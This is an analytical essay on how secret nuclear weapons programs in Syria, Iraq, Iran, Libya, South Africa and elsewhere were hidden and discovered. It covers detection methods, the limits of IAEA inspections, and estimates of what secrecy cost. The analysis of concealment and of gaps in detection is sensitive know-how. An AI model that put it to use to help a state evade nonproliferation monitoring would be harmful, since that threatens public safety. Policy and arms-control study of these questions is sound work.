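American agencies first noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians. By 2003 they had concluded that these contacts probably concerned a nuclear project, but they did not know where it was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir al-Zor region, searched satellite images of the area, and found a large unidentified building near the river. Its outside was already complete, and the disguise kept analysts from telling what it was for.

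Syria's concealment of its reactor failed because someone had taken photographs inside the building. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 and copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. The files included about three dozen color photographs of the building's interior, some of which showed North Korean workers.

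In another version, from a book that Al Majalla cites, Israeli agents broke into a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in July 2007. If that date is right, the photographs cannot have come from the laptop, because Israel showed them to American officials in April. Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence at the time, said in August 2026 that the images came from "an operation with a Syrian scientist," which fits the Vienna account better.

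The Americans spent weeks checking that the photographs were genuine, because they had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons a few years earlier. They matched windows, doors and a ventilation duct in them to satellite images. Some showed the building before Syria added the false roof and outer walls, when it still looked like the reactor at Yongbyon. A skeptical CIA review team concluded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

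Syria had hidden the rest of the program better. American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only "low confidence" that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead. President George W. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack on that basis, and proposed sending Syria an ultimatum instead. So Syria's secrecy about the other facilities kept the United States from attacking, but it did not stop Israel.

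### The strike

Olmert wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, because bombing it afterward could contaminate the Euphrates. The defense minister, Ehud Barak, argued that a careful attack soon after startup would still be safe, but the cabinet voted for an early strike. Just after midnight on September 6, 2007, eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building. At least ten workers died, perhaps as many as three dozen.

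Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, notes that the site had no visible security and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Assad later argued to the BBC that the site could not have been important because it had no protection, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). Because there were no missiles at the site, the Israelis could attack with a small force. Missiles might not have saved the reactor, though, since the Israelis jammed Syria's air defenses and Syria apparently never fired a shot.

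Secrecy also made it easier for Israel to decide to attack. The reactor's remote location made civilian deaths unlikely. Israeli planners expected that Assad would not retaliate if Israel said nothing, because he would not want to draw attention to a reactor he had illegally failed to declare. As they expected, Syria did not respond militarily, and it announced that its air defenses had driven off the intruders. The American official Elliott Abrams worried that if diplomats confronted Assad first, he might put anti-aircraft weapons or even a kindergarten near the site. Syria could not have taken such precautions from the start without admitting that the site mattered.

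To destroy the evidence, the Syrians then removed equipment at night and under tarpaulins, blew up what was left of the building on October 10 and buried the remains. Later that month, Albright and Brannan's *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (2007) became the first outside analysis to identify the site publicly, using a commercial satellite image that showed a tall building and a pumping station on the river.

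### What the IAEA found

Syria told inspectors the building had been a missile facility. When they visited in June 2008, they found particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs. The IAEA thought this unlikely, given the particles' shape and distribution. Syria also said the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but the inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment. Syria said the river pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away, but it had connected them to the plant only after the bombing.

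In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor of about 25 megawatts or more. Its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Syria gave inspectors almost no further help for more than a decade. Shortly before losing power, Assad allowed the IAEA to take samples at related sites, and Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained processed uranium.

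The new government was far more helpful. On July 17, 2026, it told the IAEA about a nuclear site previously unknown to inspectors, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA also confirmed Syria had made the fuel itself, in another plant that it should have declared. Excavators at Al Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

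This answers one of the main questions reporters asked American officials in 2008, when nobody could explain where the fuel would come from. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria apparently had a complete first load ready. NTI had earlier reported an allegation that about 50 tonnes of natural uranium was unaccounted for in Syria. Despite its weight, the fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years after the reactor was destroyed.

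There is less evidence on reprocessing. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) says that the IAEA linked one site to "planned reprocessing activities," but nobody has reported finding a reprocessing plant. Narang told MIT that Assad came within weeks of the finish line, which is true of the reactor, but Syria would still have had to run it for about a year and extract the plutonium to have enough for a bomb.

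The IAEA's board closed the Syrian case on September 9, 2026. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that the reactor type was very efficient at making weapons material but that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). He also said that nobody had asked him to investigate North Korea's role further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

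### Why South Africa finished and Syria did not

Syria could not easily have copied South Africa's cover. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a declared reactor would have brought inspectors entitled to check its fuel. Makovsky writes that Assad's father, Hafez al-Assad, had openly sought research reactors from Argentina and Russia in the 1990s, but the deals collapsed under American pressure. If they had gone through, Syria would have had a known nuclear site and trained staff, but it would still have needed to hide any plutonium production from the IAEA.

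South Africa's lack of treaty obligations therefore mattered more than its civilian explanation. It could refuse inspections without breaking any agreement, although it lost fuel supplies as a result. The same refusal by Syria would have been a violation serious enough to refer to the Security Council.

Home-grown technology also helped South Africa keep its program secret. Foreign agencies first suspected Syria because they recognized the North Koreans who kept visiting. South Africa gave them fewer such clues, though it did not work entirely alone. According to the Nuclear Museum, it traded 50 tons of uranium concentrate to Israel for 30 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. Syria could not have quickly developed its own technology in the same way, since South Africa had spent years developing its process before it had a weapons program to hide.

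The size of the weapons team explains less of the difference in outcome. South Africa kept its team small, but in Syria Suleiman also told very few people the whole story, and a single computer was still enough to expose the reactor. With a small team, fewer people can leak the secret, but the files they keep are no better protected.

The two countries also had different enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union both learned about the Kalahari site in 1977, and neither wanted South Africa to have the bomb, but they relied on diplomatic pressure. None of South Africa's neighbors could realistically have bombed Valindaba. Syria was within easy reach of Israel, which had already destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor and attacked Syria's only six months after seeing the photographs. If Syria had faced only diplomatic pressure in 2007, it would probably have had time to start its reactor.

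## What gave the programs away

Syria disguised its reactor well enough to puzzle satellite analysts for two years, but the secret got out because an official kept photographs of it on his computer. Other programs came to light through an employee, a group of exiles or a network of suppliers. Outsiders did not get their first clue from heat, leaking gas or stray particles in any of the cases below.

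In the table, "confirmed" means that outsiders had firm evidence or the government admitted the work. The dates of first suspicion are the earliest on public record, and intelligence agencies may have suspected the programs sooner.

| Program | Secret work began | First foreign suspicion | Confirmed | Main source | Stage at confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Dimona reactor | 1957 | Summer 1960 | December 1960 | Tip from a company official, then imagery | Under construction |
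| Israel: reprocessing plant | 1957 | December 1960 | 1986 | Employee | Perhaps 100–200 weapons |
| South Africa: weapons | 1974 | Mid-1970s | 1993 | Own announcement (imagery of the test site in 1977) | Six weapons, already dismantled |
| Argentina: diffusion plant | 1978 | None known | November 1983 | Own announcement | Working pilot plant |
| Brazil: centrifuges | 1978 | By 1985 | September 1987 | Own announcement | Small amounts of slightly enriched uranium |
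| Iraq: calutrons | 1981 | Late 1970s, of weapons work in general | July 1991 | Defector, then inspection | 8 of 70 main separators running |
| Libya: centrifuges | Early 1980s; main orders from 1997 | By 2000, of the main orders | Late 2003 | Agents and intercepted purchases | Crates of parts, no enrichment |
| Iran: Kalaye and Natanz | 1985 | By 1995 | February 2003 | Exiles, then inspection | 19-machine test; larger plants under construction |
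| Iran: Fordow | Between 2002 and 2007 | Not public | September 2009 | Western intelligence | Tunnels and pipes, no centrifuges |
| Syria: reactor | About 2001 | 2003 | Spring 2007 | Agents | Almost complete |
| North Korea: centrifuges | Unknown | By 2002 | November 2010 | Own disclosure | 2,000 centrifuges installed |

### People and purchases

A secret program needs a lot of people. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of a 2005 National Academies study, reports that South Africa's weapons program employed about 1,000 people in all, though never more than 300 at once. The chapter estimates that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred.

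Anyone who knows about a secret program could expose it. Suppose 300 people know the secret and each has one chance in 1,000 of revealing it in a given year. The program then has a 26% chance of exposure each year and about a 95% chance over ten years. The real odds must vary widely, because South Africa kept its bombs secret until it had dismantled them, and Israel's underground plant ran for about 20 years before Vanunu went to a newspaper. The panel suggested making exposure more likely through "societal verification," meaning laws that require people to report violations and protect those who do.

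Purchases leave records that the buyer doesn't control. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project that used machine learning to search public trade data for illicit nuclear deals. A search of more than four million records produced 50 new leads, and the US government put at least ten of the entities the project identified on an export control list. But trade data can only expose a buyer whose orders look suspicious to someone, and Iraq's orders for calutron parts did not, so NTI's suggestion that such tools may eventually make it impossible to evade detection seems too hopeful.

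Physical traces helped most once inspectors were in the right place, as with the uranium particles at Natanz and in Syria. Such traces could also show what was happening at a known site. In 1986 American analysts saw steam rising from the cooling tower of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which confirmed that the reactor had started up.

But the historical record is a poor test of what sensors could find, because there has been no robust detection network. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* attributes this to high costs, weak detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals.

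### Suspicion without proof

Foreign governments often suspected a program years before they could prove it existed. According to the National Academies, evidence that Iran had a secret centrifuge program began to emerge publicly as early as 1995, about eight years before Iran declared Natanz. Inspectors may know that a country wants a bomb without knowing which building to visit. Intelligence agencies that do know may also keep quiet to protect their sources or learn more, as they did with Libya.

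Detecting a program late can mean losing a chance to stop it. On December 13, 1960, the US Intelligence Board asked the CIA to find out why nobody had recognized Dimona sooner. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* argues that the late 1950s may have been the only time when Washington could have persuaded Israel to give up the project in exchange for a security guarantee. Nobody can know whether Israel would have accepted, but earlier detection would at least have let Washington press France while de Gaulle was trying to end French help.

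Analysts also tended to look for the program they would have run themselves. They dismissed calutrons as obsolete, did not expect Argentina to build a diffusion plant, and assumed for years that Israel had yet to decide on reprocessing. In 2005 the National Academies panel still considered it highly unlikely that a state would choose calutrons or gaseous diffusion for secret enrichment unless it could not get centrifuges, which had been Iraq's situation.

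Early discovery did not always stop a program. The United States knew by the mid-1970s that Pakistan was seeking a bomb, identified its secret enrichment plant at Kahuta early on, and cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979, but Pakistan still built the bomb. By contrast, the panel credits early warning with giving American diplomats time to influence leaders in South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden and Switzerland, all of which abandoned their programs. Discovery seems to have mattered most when the country that made it had leverage over the other government or was willing to use force, as Israel was in Syria.

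### The inspectors' record

Nuclear inspections have an excellent record at declared plants, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq planned to do so in 1990 but never did.

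Inspectors working under these standard agreements missed undeclared facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. The IAEA's failures continued after the 1991 Gulf War because states that had not accepted the Additional Protocol remained under the older, weaker rules. Syria, for example, was building its reactor a decade after Iraq had shown how weak those rules were.

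The negotiators had not designed the standard agreements to find secret plants. Baker collects several explanations from experts, who offer little evidence for them. The negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find and report such plants, thought that few countries could build a complete set of their own, or believed that governments would never accept inspectors roaming freely. The IAEA also had no good way to search for hidden sites.

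The expectation about intelligence agencies was partly right. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, inspectors began investigating undeclared sites mainly because of intelligence tips. Some analysts argue that American intelligence told the IAEA about Natanz before the exiles revealed it. In Iraq, the inspectors had special powers after the war. Ordinary inspections clearly succeeded only in North Korea, where they showed that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

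Baker found no major failure in states that had accepted the Additional Protocol, but the protocol has rarely been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program under it, and inspectors found traces of uranium at three undeclared locations there. Investigations can also be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

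### How much a state could hide

The National Academies panel estimated how much plutonium and HEU a state could hide from a strict verification system if the material had already been made. Even a thorough audit would leave an uncertainty of at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for HEU. A state could not safely hide that much, because the inspectors' estimate might happen to be accurate. In the panel's example, inspectors know a stock of 100 tons to within 2 tons. A state that hides 0.4 tons has a 94% chance of escaping statistical detection, but its chances drop sharply if it hides more.

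On this basis, the panel judged that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and Israel, India and Pakistan enough for one or two at most. In South Africa, where the government cooperated fully, inspectors reduced the uncertainty to less than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or about one bomb's worth by the IAEA's benchmark.

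For new production, the panel gave no number, but it thought that no state could run a complete secret program without eventually being discovered if all states declared their nuclear sites and let inspectors visit suspicious ones. To make enough material for ten bombs a year, a state would need 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium each year, plus either a reactor of about 250 megawatts or about 10,000 centrifuges.

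The panel thought it was practically impossible to hide plutonium production, largely because infrared satellites would detect the reactor's heat. But a reactor doesn't give off that heat until it starts up. While the panel was writing, Syria was building a reactor about a tenth as powerful as the one the panel considered, and Israel found it only shortly before it was due to start.

The centrifuges would be much easier to hide. All 10,000 would fit in about 10,000 square meters and use roughly 300 kW, comparable to many large commercial buildings. The panel therefore relied less on finding the plant than on noticing something else, such as the uranium supply, the imports or one of the several hundred employees.

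### Why small centrifuge plants are hard to find

A plant for a single bomb a year would be smaller still. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, estimated that it would need about 1,000 Pakistani P-2-type centrifuges, 500 square meters of space and 200 kW of power. The power per machine is several times the panel's figure, but it would still not make the building stand out in satellite images.

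Habib investigated whether the magnetic fields of centrifuge motors might reveal a clandestine enrichment plant. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so even under favorable conditions a detector would have to be within one or two kilometers of the plant. Because the motors are out of step with one another, a plant with ten times as many produces a field only about three times as strong, which extends the range by about half. Habib concluded that the method could not work at long range.

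Air sampling has a similar problem. Wood and colleagues explain that little gas escapes from a centrifuge plant, because most of its pipes are below atmospheric pressure, and that nobody could detect the traces more than a few kilometers away. A 1999 IAEA study, which the National Academies describe, estimated that a plant making one bomb's worth of HEU a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even if a plant released the full gram, 26 sampling stations could cover only a tiny fraction of a million square kilometers of the Middle East.

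The same study estimated that reprocessing plants would be much easier to detect because they release the radioactive gas krypton-85. Sensors could detect even a small plant from more than 100 km away, by its estimate. However, the International Panel on Fissile Materials warns that decades of reprocessing worldwide have left so much krypton-85 in the air that the little added by a small secret plant is hard to notice.

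The best target for detection may be the conversion plant that supplies the centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, proposes looking for these plants instead of the centrifuges. Escaping hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form a dust that comes only from uranium processing. Ten years later, in MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp imagined spreading cheap solar-powered sensors across a country and using weather data to trace the dust back to a few buildings. At the time, nobody had built a detector that was both cheap and sensitive enough.

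### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask what happens if tools for hiding a program improve faster than tools for finding one. Their model gives a state's ability to hide a score P, which starts at 20, and outsiders' ability to detect a score D, which starts at 50. The gap between them determines the chance of detection:

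chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

If the two scores, P and D, are equal, outsiders have a 55% chance of finding a program, and the chance never falls below 10%. P rises toward a ceiling of 120 as AI, 3D printing and other technologies make secret work easier. D rises only in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have usually improved detection in bursts after a crisis. The model also assumes one secret attempt to build a bomb every 20 years on average.

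The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. In the last column, governments invest early and heavily in detection, which raises D by 32 points within six years and makes detection more sensitive to the gap.

| Initial doubling time of the ability to hide | Normal detection upgrades | Large early investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
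| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

About a third of attempts would go undetected in the slowest scenario and four-fifths in the fastest, where better detection hardly helps. If more states also tried because hiding was easier, the fastest scenario would produce 1.44 undetected attempts, or 0.90 with the extra investment. Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world governments would do better to control the technologies that make hiding easier and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. In 2014 Kemp also called for more attention to motives, because centrifuges had become so easy to build and hide.

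Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast, and its numbers should be read with that in mind. They say they calibrated it to the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detection, but with their starting scores the formula gives more than 99.99%. The IAEA's goal also applies to material diverted from known stocks, which is much easier to detect than a secret plant. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%. The comparison between slow and fast progress is still useful, but the model is little help in estimating how likely a secret program is to succeed today.

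### The programs nobody found

Allison and Herzog support their assumed rate of attempts by counting four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They exclude the two that began before then, which leaves a rate close to the one they assumed. But their count omits Libya and any state that was never caught.

The table of programs at the start of this section also omits any program that stayed secret, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. Suppose ten secret programs eventually became known. The detection rate would be 100% if no others existed, 67% if five more stayed secret, and 50% if ten more did, but the table would be the same in all three cases.

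Baker gives two reasons to think few programs have stayed secret. A state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason applies only to programs that succeed. A government that quietly gave up after a few years would have little to gain from admitting it had tried.

The public record is also incomplete, which affects the lessons drawn from it. Intelligence agencies often keep their technical methods secret, and Western governments have said little about how they found Fordow, so human sources may look more important than they were. Confirming that a program existed has often taken five years or more, so the most recent programs are the most likely to be missing from the record.

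Parts of a program can stay hidden after the program itself is discovered. Syria's reactor fuel stayed hidden until 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) publicly identified a suspected North Korean enrichment site called Kangsong, and cited officials who said that more than half of the country's known nuclear sites were outside Yongbyon.

The four programs that governments disclosed themselves provide a rough check on foreign intelligence, because they would have become public even if no foreign agency had found them. Foreign agencies already knew a good deal about Brazil's program. They strongly suspected that South Africa had a bomb and that North Korea was enriching uranium, but had confirmed neither. The National Academies list Argentina among the countries whose plans the United States noticed early, yet Argentina's diffusion plant took the CIA by surprise.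 Four cases are too few to give a rate, but they cast doubt on the panel's claim that American intelligence learned of every known program at a relatively early stage.

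## How much of the cost was due to secrecy

Narang has argued that secrecy helps the governments trying to stop a bomb, because it makes weapons programs inefficient and gives outsiders time to find them, according to remarks in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017). Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya cost hundreds of times as much per unit of enrichment capacity as a commercial centrifuge plant, mostly because of Iraq's technology, small scale and inexperience. The costs that clearly came from secrecy were much smaller, probably less than the cost of everything else in the program.

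### A formula for the premium

The money part of the concealment premium can be written as a ratio:

cost ratio = (C_secret / Q_secret) ÷ (C_open / Q_open)

The ratio is the secret program's C/Q divided by the open program's C/Q, where C is a program's cost and Q is its yearly capacity. The open program is the best one the same state could have run without hiding it. A ratio of 1 means secrecy added nothing to the cost of each unit of capacity, and a ratio of 1.5 means each unit cost 50% more. Dividing by capacity also accounts for lost output. If a state avoids notice by building a plant half the size for 80% of the cost, its ratio is 1.6.

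Delay should be measured separately from money, as the number of years that secrecy added. No single way of converting those years into money suits every state, because a leader who expects a war soon may value one year above the whole budget.

The chance of losing the whole program is a third quantity. Nobody knows this probability for any real state, hidden or open, so including it in the cost ratio would obscure how much of the result was a guess. Suppose hiding raises the cost ratio to 1.2, and only half of hidden programs survive long enough to produce a weapon. If every open program survived, hiding would cost 2.4 times as much per surviving program. But open programs can be lost too, as when Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had declared. If only 30% of open programs survived, the ratio would fall to 0.72, making hiding cheaper.

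### What Tarmiya cost per unit of capacity

Iraq is the best case for a calculation because estimates of both the cost and the planned capacity are public. Davis and Kay put Tarmiya's planned output at 15–30 kg of HEU a year. At 193 SWU per kilogram, a centrifuge plant would need about 2,900 to 5,800 SWU a year to match it. Dividing their cost estimate of $2–3 billion by that capacity gives between $350,000 and $1 million per SWU of yearly capacity.

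A modern commercial plant costs about $1,200 on the same measure. World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity* reports that Urenco invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant, which produces 4.3 million SWU a year. Nuclear Engineering International reports that an expansion of 2.1 million SWU will bring the total to well over $8 billion, so the new capacity will cost at least $1,400 per SWU of annual capacity.

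| Plant | Cost | SWU a year | Cost per SWU of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco, New Mexico | $5 billion | 4.3 million | $1,200 |
| Centrifuge plant (Office of Technology Assessment) | $100–500 million | 58,000 | $1,700–8,600 |
| Libya's order from Khan | $100 million | 50,000 | $2,000 |
| One-bomb-a-year centrifuge plant (Kemp) | $20 million | 4,800 | $4,100 |
| Calutron plant (Office of Technology Assessment) | At least $200 million | 2,900 | At least $69,000 |
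| Tarmiya, as planned | $2–3 billion | 2,900–5,800 | $350,000–1 million |

Tarmiya therefore cost roughly 300 to 900 times as much per SWU as Urenco's plant. The two costs are in dollars of different years, and correcting for inflation would widen the gap.

The cost is the weakest number in the calculation. Albright reports that Iraq's Yugoslav contract for the main buildings was worth about $110 million, and that Iraq set aside another $55 million for the chemical recovery buildings and the power supply station. Construction therefore accounts for less than a tenth of Davis and Kay's figure, and most of the rest must be equipment and staff. Albright's figure, more than $1 billion, covers all five enrichment methods that Iraq tried. He also cites a projection from a 1987 Iraqi planning study of only 12.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or about 2,500 SWU. Dividing his cost figure by that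 output gives at least $400,000 per SWU, which is still within the range in the table.

Using planned capacity also makes Tarmiya look more productive than it was. Its eight separators produced about 5% of their design output in November 1990, their best month. By the separative work formula, all the uranium that Iraq enriched with calutrons at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya took only about 11 SWU, which two dozen of Iran's early centrifuges could do in a year. Albright thinks that without better separators the finished plant might have made only a few kilograms a year. At 3 kg a year, the cost would be $3.5–5 million per SWU. But that figure reflects how badly the machines worked, and an open program could have had bad machines too.

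### The electricity ceiling

Tarmiya's 175 MW substation could have supplied the plant with at most about 1.5 billion kWh a year, or between 260,000 and 530,000 kWh for each SWU of planned output. The Office of Technology Assessment gives 100–200 kWh per SWU for centrifuges, so Tarmiya's upper limit is more than a thousand times higher.

Actual use would probably have been far lower. Tarmiya's planned output would have taken only 7 to 20 MW of steady power, based on the office's figures for American wartime calutrons. But Davis and Kay counted transformers with a combined capacity of about 157 to 182 MW in the separator buildings, so the substation was not obviously too large for the equipment it fed. Iraq may have left a very wide margin, or its magnets may have needed much more power than the office's figures imply.

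Even at full load, electricity would not have been one of the program's main expenses. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kWh, a year's supply would have cost about $77 million, or 3–4% of Davis and Kay's estimate for the plant, and Iraq's own power was probably cheaper. The power use mattered more because it could reveal the plant. Albright writes that Iraq buried the power lines to conceal how much electricity the plant used.

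### Why the ratio of hundreds is not the premium

Urenco's New Mexico plant is the wrong baseline for measuring the cost of secrecy, because Iraq could not have run it. Urenco has decades of experience, and the plant is about a thousand times the size of Iraq's at Tarmiya.

The gap in the table has two parts. Enrichment at the Office of Technology Assessment's calutron plant costs about 60 times as much per SWU as Urenco's. An open Iraqi program that had to use calutrons would have paid for that inefficiency too. Tarmiya cost 5 to 15 times as much per SWU as the office's plant. If calutrons were Iraq's best available method, this second factor includes any extra spending due to secrecy, along with the costs of inexperience, bad management and the factories Iraq built to make its own components. The factor is probably also too high, because the office gave a minimum cost, while Davis and Kay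 counted all the equipment and personnel.

South Africa provides a rough check because it also used a wasteful, domestically developed enrichment process but announced its plant. If its weapons program cost $300 million and the plant's capacity was 10,000 SWU a year, it spent $30,000 per SWU of annual capacity, less than a tenth of Tarmiya's figure. South Africa's figure could be too low, since its officials may have counted much of the plant's cost as spending on reactor fuel.

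The result would be very different if Iraq could have built centrifuges openly. Tarmiya cost 40 to 600 times as much as the Office of Technology Assessment's centrifuge plant. But Iraqi scientists had judged centrifuges too difficult, and only one of the seven advantages they saw in calutrons concerned avoiding attention. An open program could have used centrifuges only if foreign experts had helped a government that admitted it wanted a bomb. German engineers did help Iraq from 1988, but they did so secretly.

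### Adding up Iraq's secrecy costs

A better way to estimate Iraq's premium is to add up the extra cost of the things it did because it was hiding. The clearest example is its decision to copy foreign power supplies instead of ordering them in bulk. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, Iraq paid an American company about $1 million in 1988 for six, including spare parts and training. At that price, the nearly 1,500 that Tarmiya needed would have cost about $250 million.

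Copying foreign manufacturers' products may have saved Iraq money. It found that the parts were neither expensive nor hard to get, while an open buyer would have had to pay the manufacturers' prices. Iraq mainly gave up the time its engineers spent on the work.

For many other items, secrecy seems to have cost almost nothing, since a false explanation adds little expense if the seller accepts it. Iraq bought all the vacuum pumps it needed for Tarmiya abroad, although its experts believed Iraq could have made them. A Finnish company supplied about 540 tonnes of specialized copper conductors, nearly enough for the whole plant. Iraqi officials worried that these orders would expose the program, but the company apparently never voiced suspicion. Iraq also bought 3,600 tonnes of soft iron for Tarmiya from European foundries.

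A deliberately high estimate of the cost of secrecy might assume that copying doubled the cost of the power supplies, adding $250 million. It might also count the full cost of the buildings at Ash Sharqat, a duplicate of the Tarmiya plant. If they cost as much as Tarmiya's, that adds $165 million, although Iraq would have had good reason to want a spare plant even in an open program. Using Davis and Kay's figures, these assumptions imply that secrecy multiplied the cost by about 1.15 to 1.25, or by about 1.7 if the whole enrichment effort cost only $1 billion.

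These estimates leave out small items, such as the buried cables, and also the largest sacrifice, doing without foreign experts. Those experts might have saved Iraq some money by steering it away from bad designs, but they would mainly have sped up the program.

### Fordow, Tarmiya and Natanz

Fordow had less capacity than Tarmiya but was far more compact. FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* estimates Fordow's capacity at 1,500 SWU a year, between a quarter and a half of what Iraq planned for Tarmiya. Iran Watch estimates that 3,000 centrifuges need about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square meters). Tarmiya's main separator building alone covered more than three times that area.

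At Iran's 2009 rate of half an SWU per machine, the 50,000 centrifuges planned for Natanz would have done 25,000 SWU a year, nearly seventeen times as much as Fordow. If Iran had built Fordow instead of Natanz, it would have given up 94% of its capacity to hide the plant in a mountain.

But Iran built both. If it intended Fordow only to finish enriching partly enriched uranium, as the archive suggests, the plant's small size did not reduce Iran's planned output.

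The gap between Fordow and Natanz also narrowed, because Iran never filled the main plant at Natanz as planned. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* lists 82 cascades operating at the main plant in May 2025. Fordow's 3,000 places would hold about 18 cascades if each had 166 machines, as one cascade at Fordow did.

There is no published cost for Fordow, so this example is hypothetical. At Kemp's price per SWU, a plant of Fordow's capacity would cost about $6 million in an ordinary building. If the tunnels cost another $50 million, the total would be nine times as high. But an open program would probably have wanted most of that rock anyway, for protection. If only a quarter of the tunnelling cost was for secrecy, the secret plant would cost about 1.3 times as much as an open one. So a tunnel can multiply the cost of a cheap centrifuge plant even if it costs the state little and most of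 the expense has nothing to do with secrecy.

### What Libya's price can show

Libya's order works out at $2,000 per SWU of yearly capacity, or $4,000 if the price was the $200 million that the Libyans remembered. The lower figure is about 70% more than Urenco's $1,200, but the gap doesn't measure the smugglers' markup, because Urenco's plant is 86 times as large and uses different machines. The markup would be the difference between what Libya paid and what an open buyer would have paid for the same equipment, but no legitimate seller was offering Libya 10,000 of these centrifuges.

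The cost ratio also isn't meaningful when a program has no capacity. Libya never received a working plant, so its cost per SWU was infinite. Former CIA director George Tenet claimed that anyone with $100 million could become a nuclear power. Hymans quotes this in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* as an example of people exaggerating how easy it is to build a bomb. Libya had agreed to pay about that much and was still nowhere near having a bomb.

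### Time to a first weapon

The time states took to build their first weapon is another possible measure of how much secrecy slowed them. Hymans counts seventeen serious attempts. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took about seventeen years.

The later programs took ten years longer on average than the early ones, but that difference is not a clean measure of the delay caused by secrecy, because the early programs were not all open and the later ones were not all hidden in Narang's sense. Israel, one of the early programs, took about ten years from its agreement with France to its first devices, and it deceived American visitors for much of that time. By Hymans's dates, China took nine years and India ten, so Israel's deception did not make it unusually slow.

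The later successes, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, fit the secrecy explanation even less well. South Africa is the only successful hider in Narang's count, but it was also the only one of the three to finish fairly quickly, as Michael Chase notes in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book. If South Africa took eight years, for instance, the other two must have averaged more than 21 years for the three to average 17. The United States tolerated Pakistan's program for much of that time.

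With so few cases, moving one country can reverse the result. The IndraStra article treats North Korea's secretive program as an exception to Narang's remark about inefficiency, but the later count of successful hiders leaves it out. Counting North Korea as a hider makes the successful hiders look slow on average, while counting it as a sheltered state leaves only one successful hider, which looks fast.

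The average times to a first weapon also leave out every program that never built one. Much else changed after 1970, too. The later programs were mostly in poorer countries with less industry, and exporters were tightening their controls.

Comparisons within a single case are more useful, although they are rough too. Israel built its first devices at most about two years later than American forecasts had predicted. Syria built its reactor about as fast as North Korea had built the reactor it was copied from. Iraq's centrifuge team, with German help, reached a workable machine about six years faster than its calutron team did without foreign experts, so six years is a reasonable upper limit for how long refusing foreign help delayed Iraq.

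### Secrecy or mismanagement?

Hymans argues instead that the slow programs were slow because their leaders managed them badly. In his account, scientists build bombs efficiently when they control their own work. Governments with strong professional institutions usually let them, but in states dominated by one leader, politicians interfere and reward flattery over competence. The states that failed started with a higher average income per person than the states that succeeded, so money does not explain the pattern.

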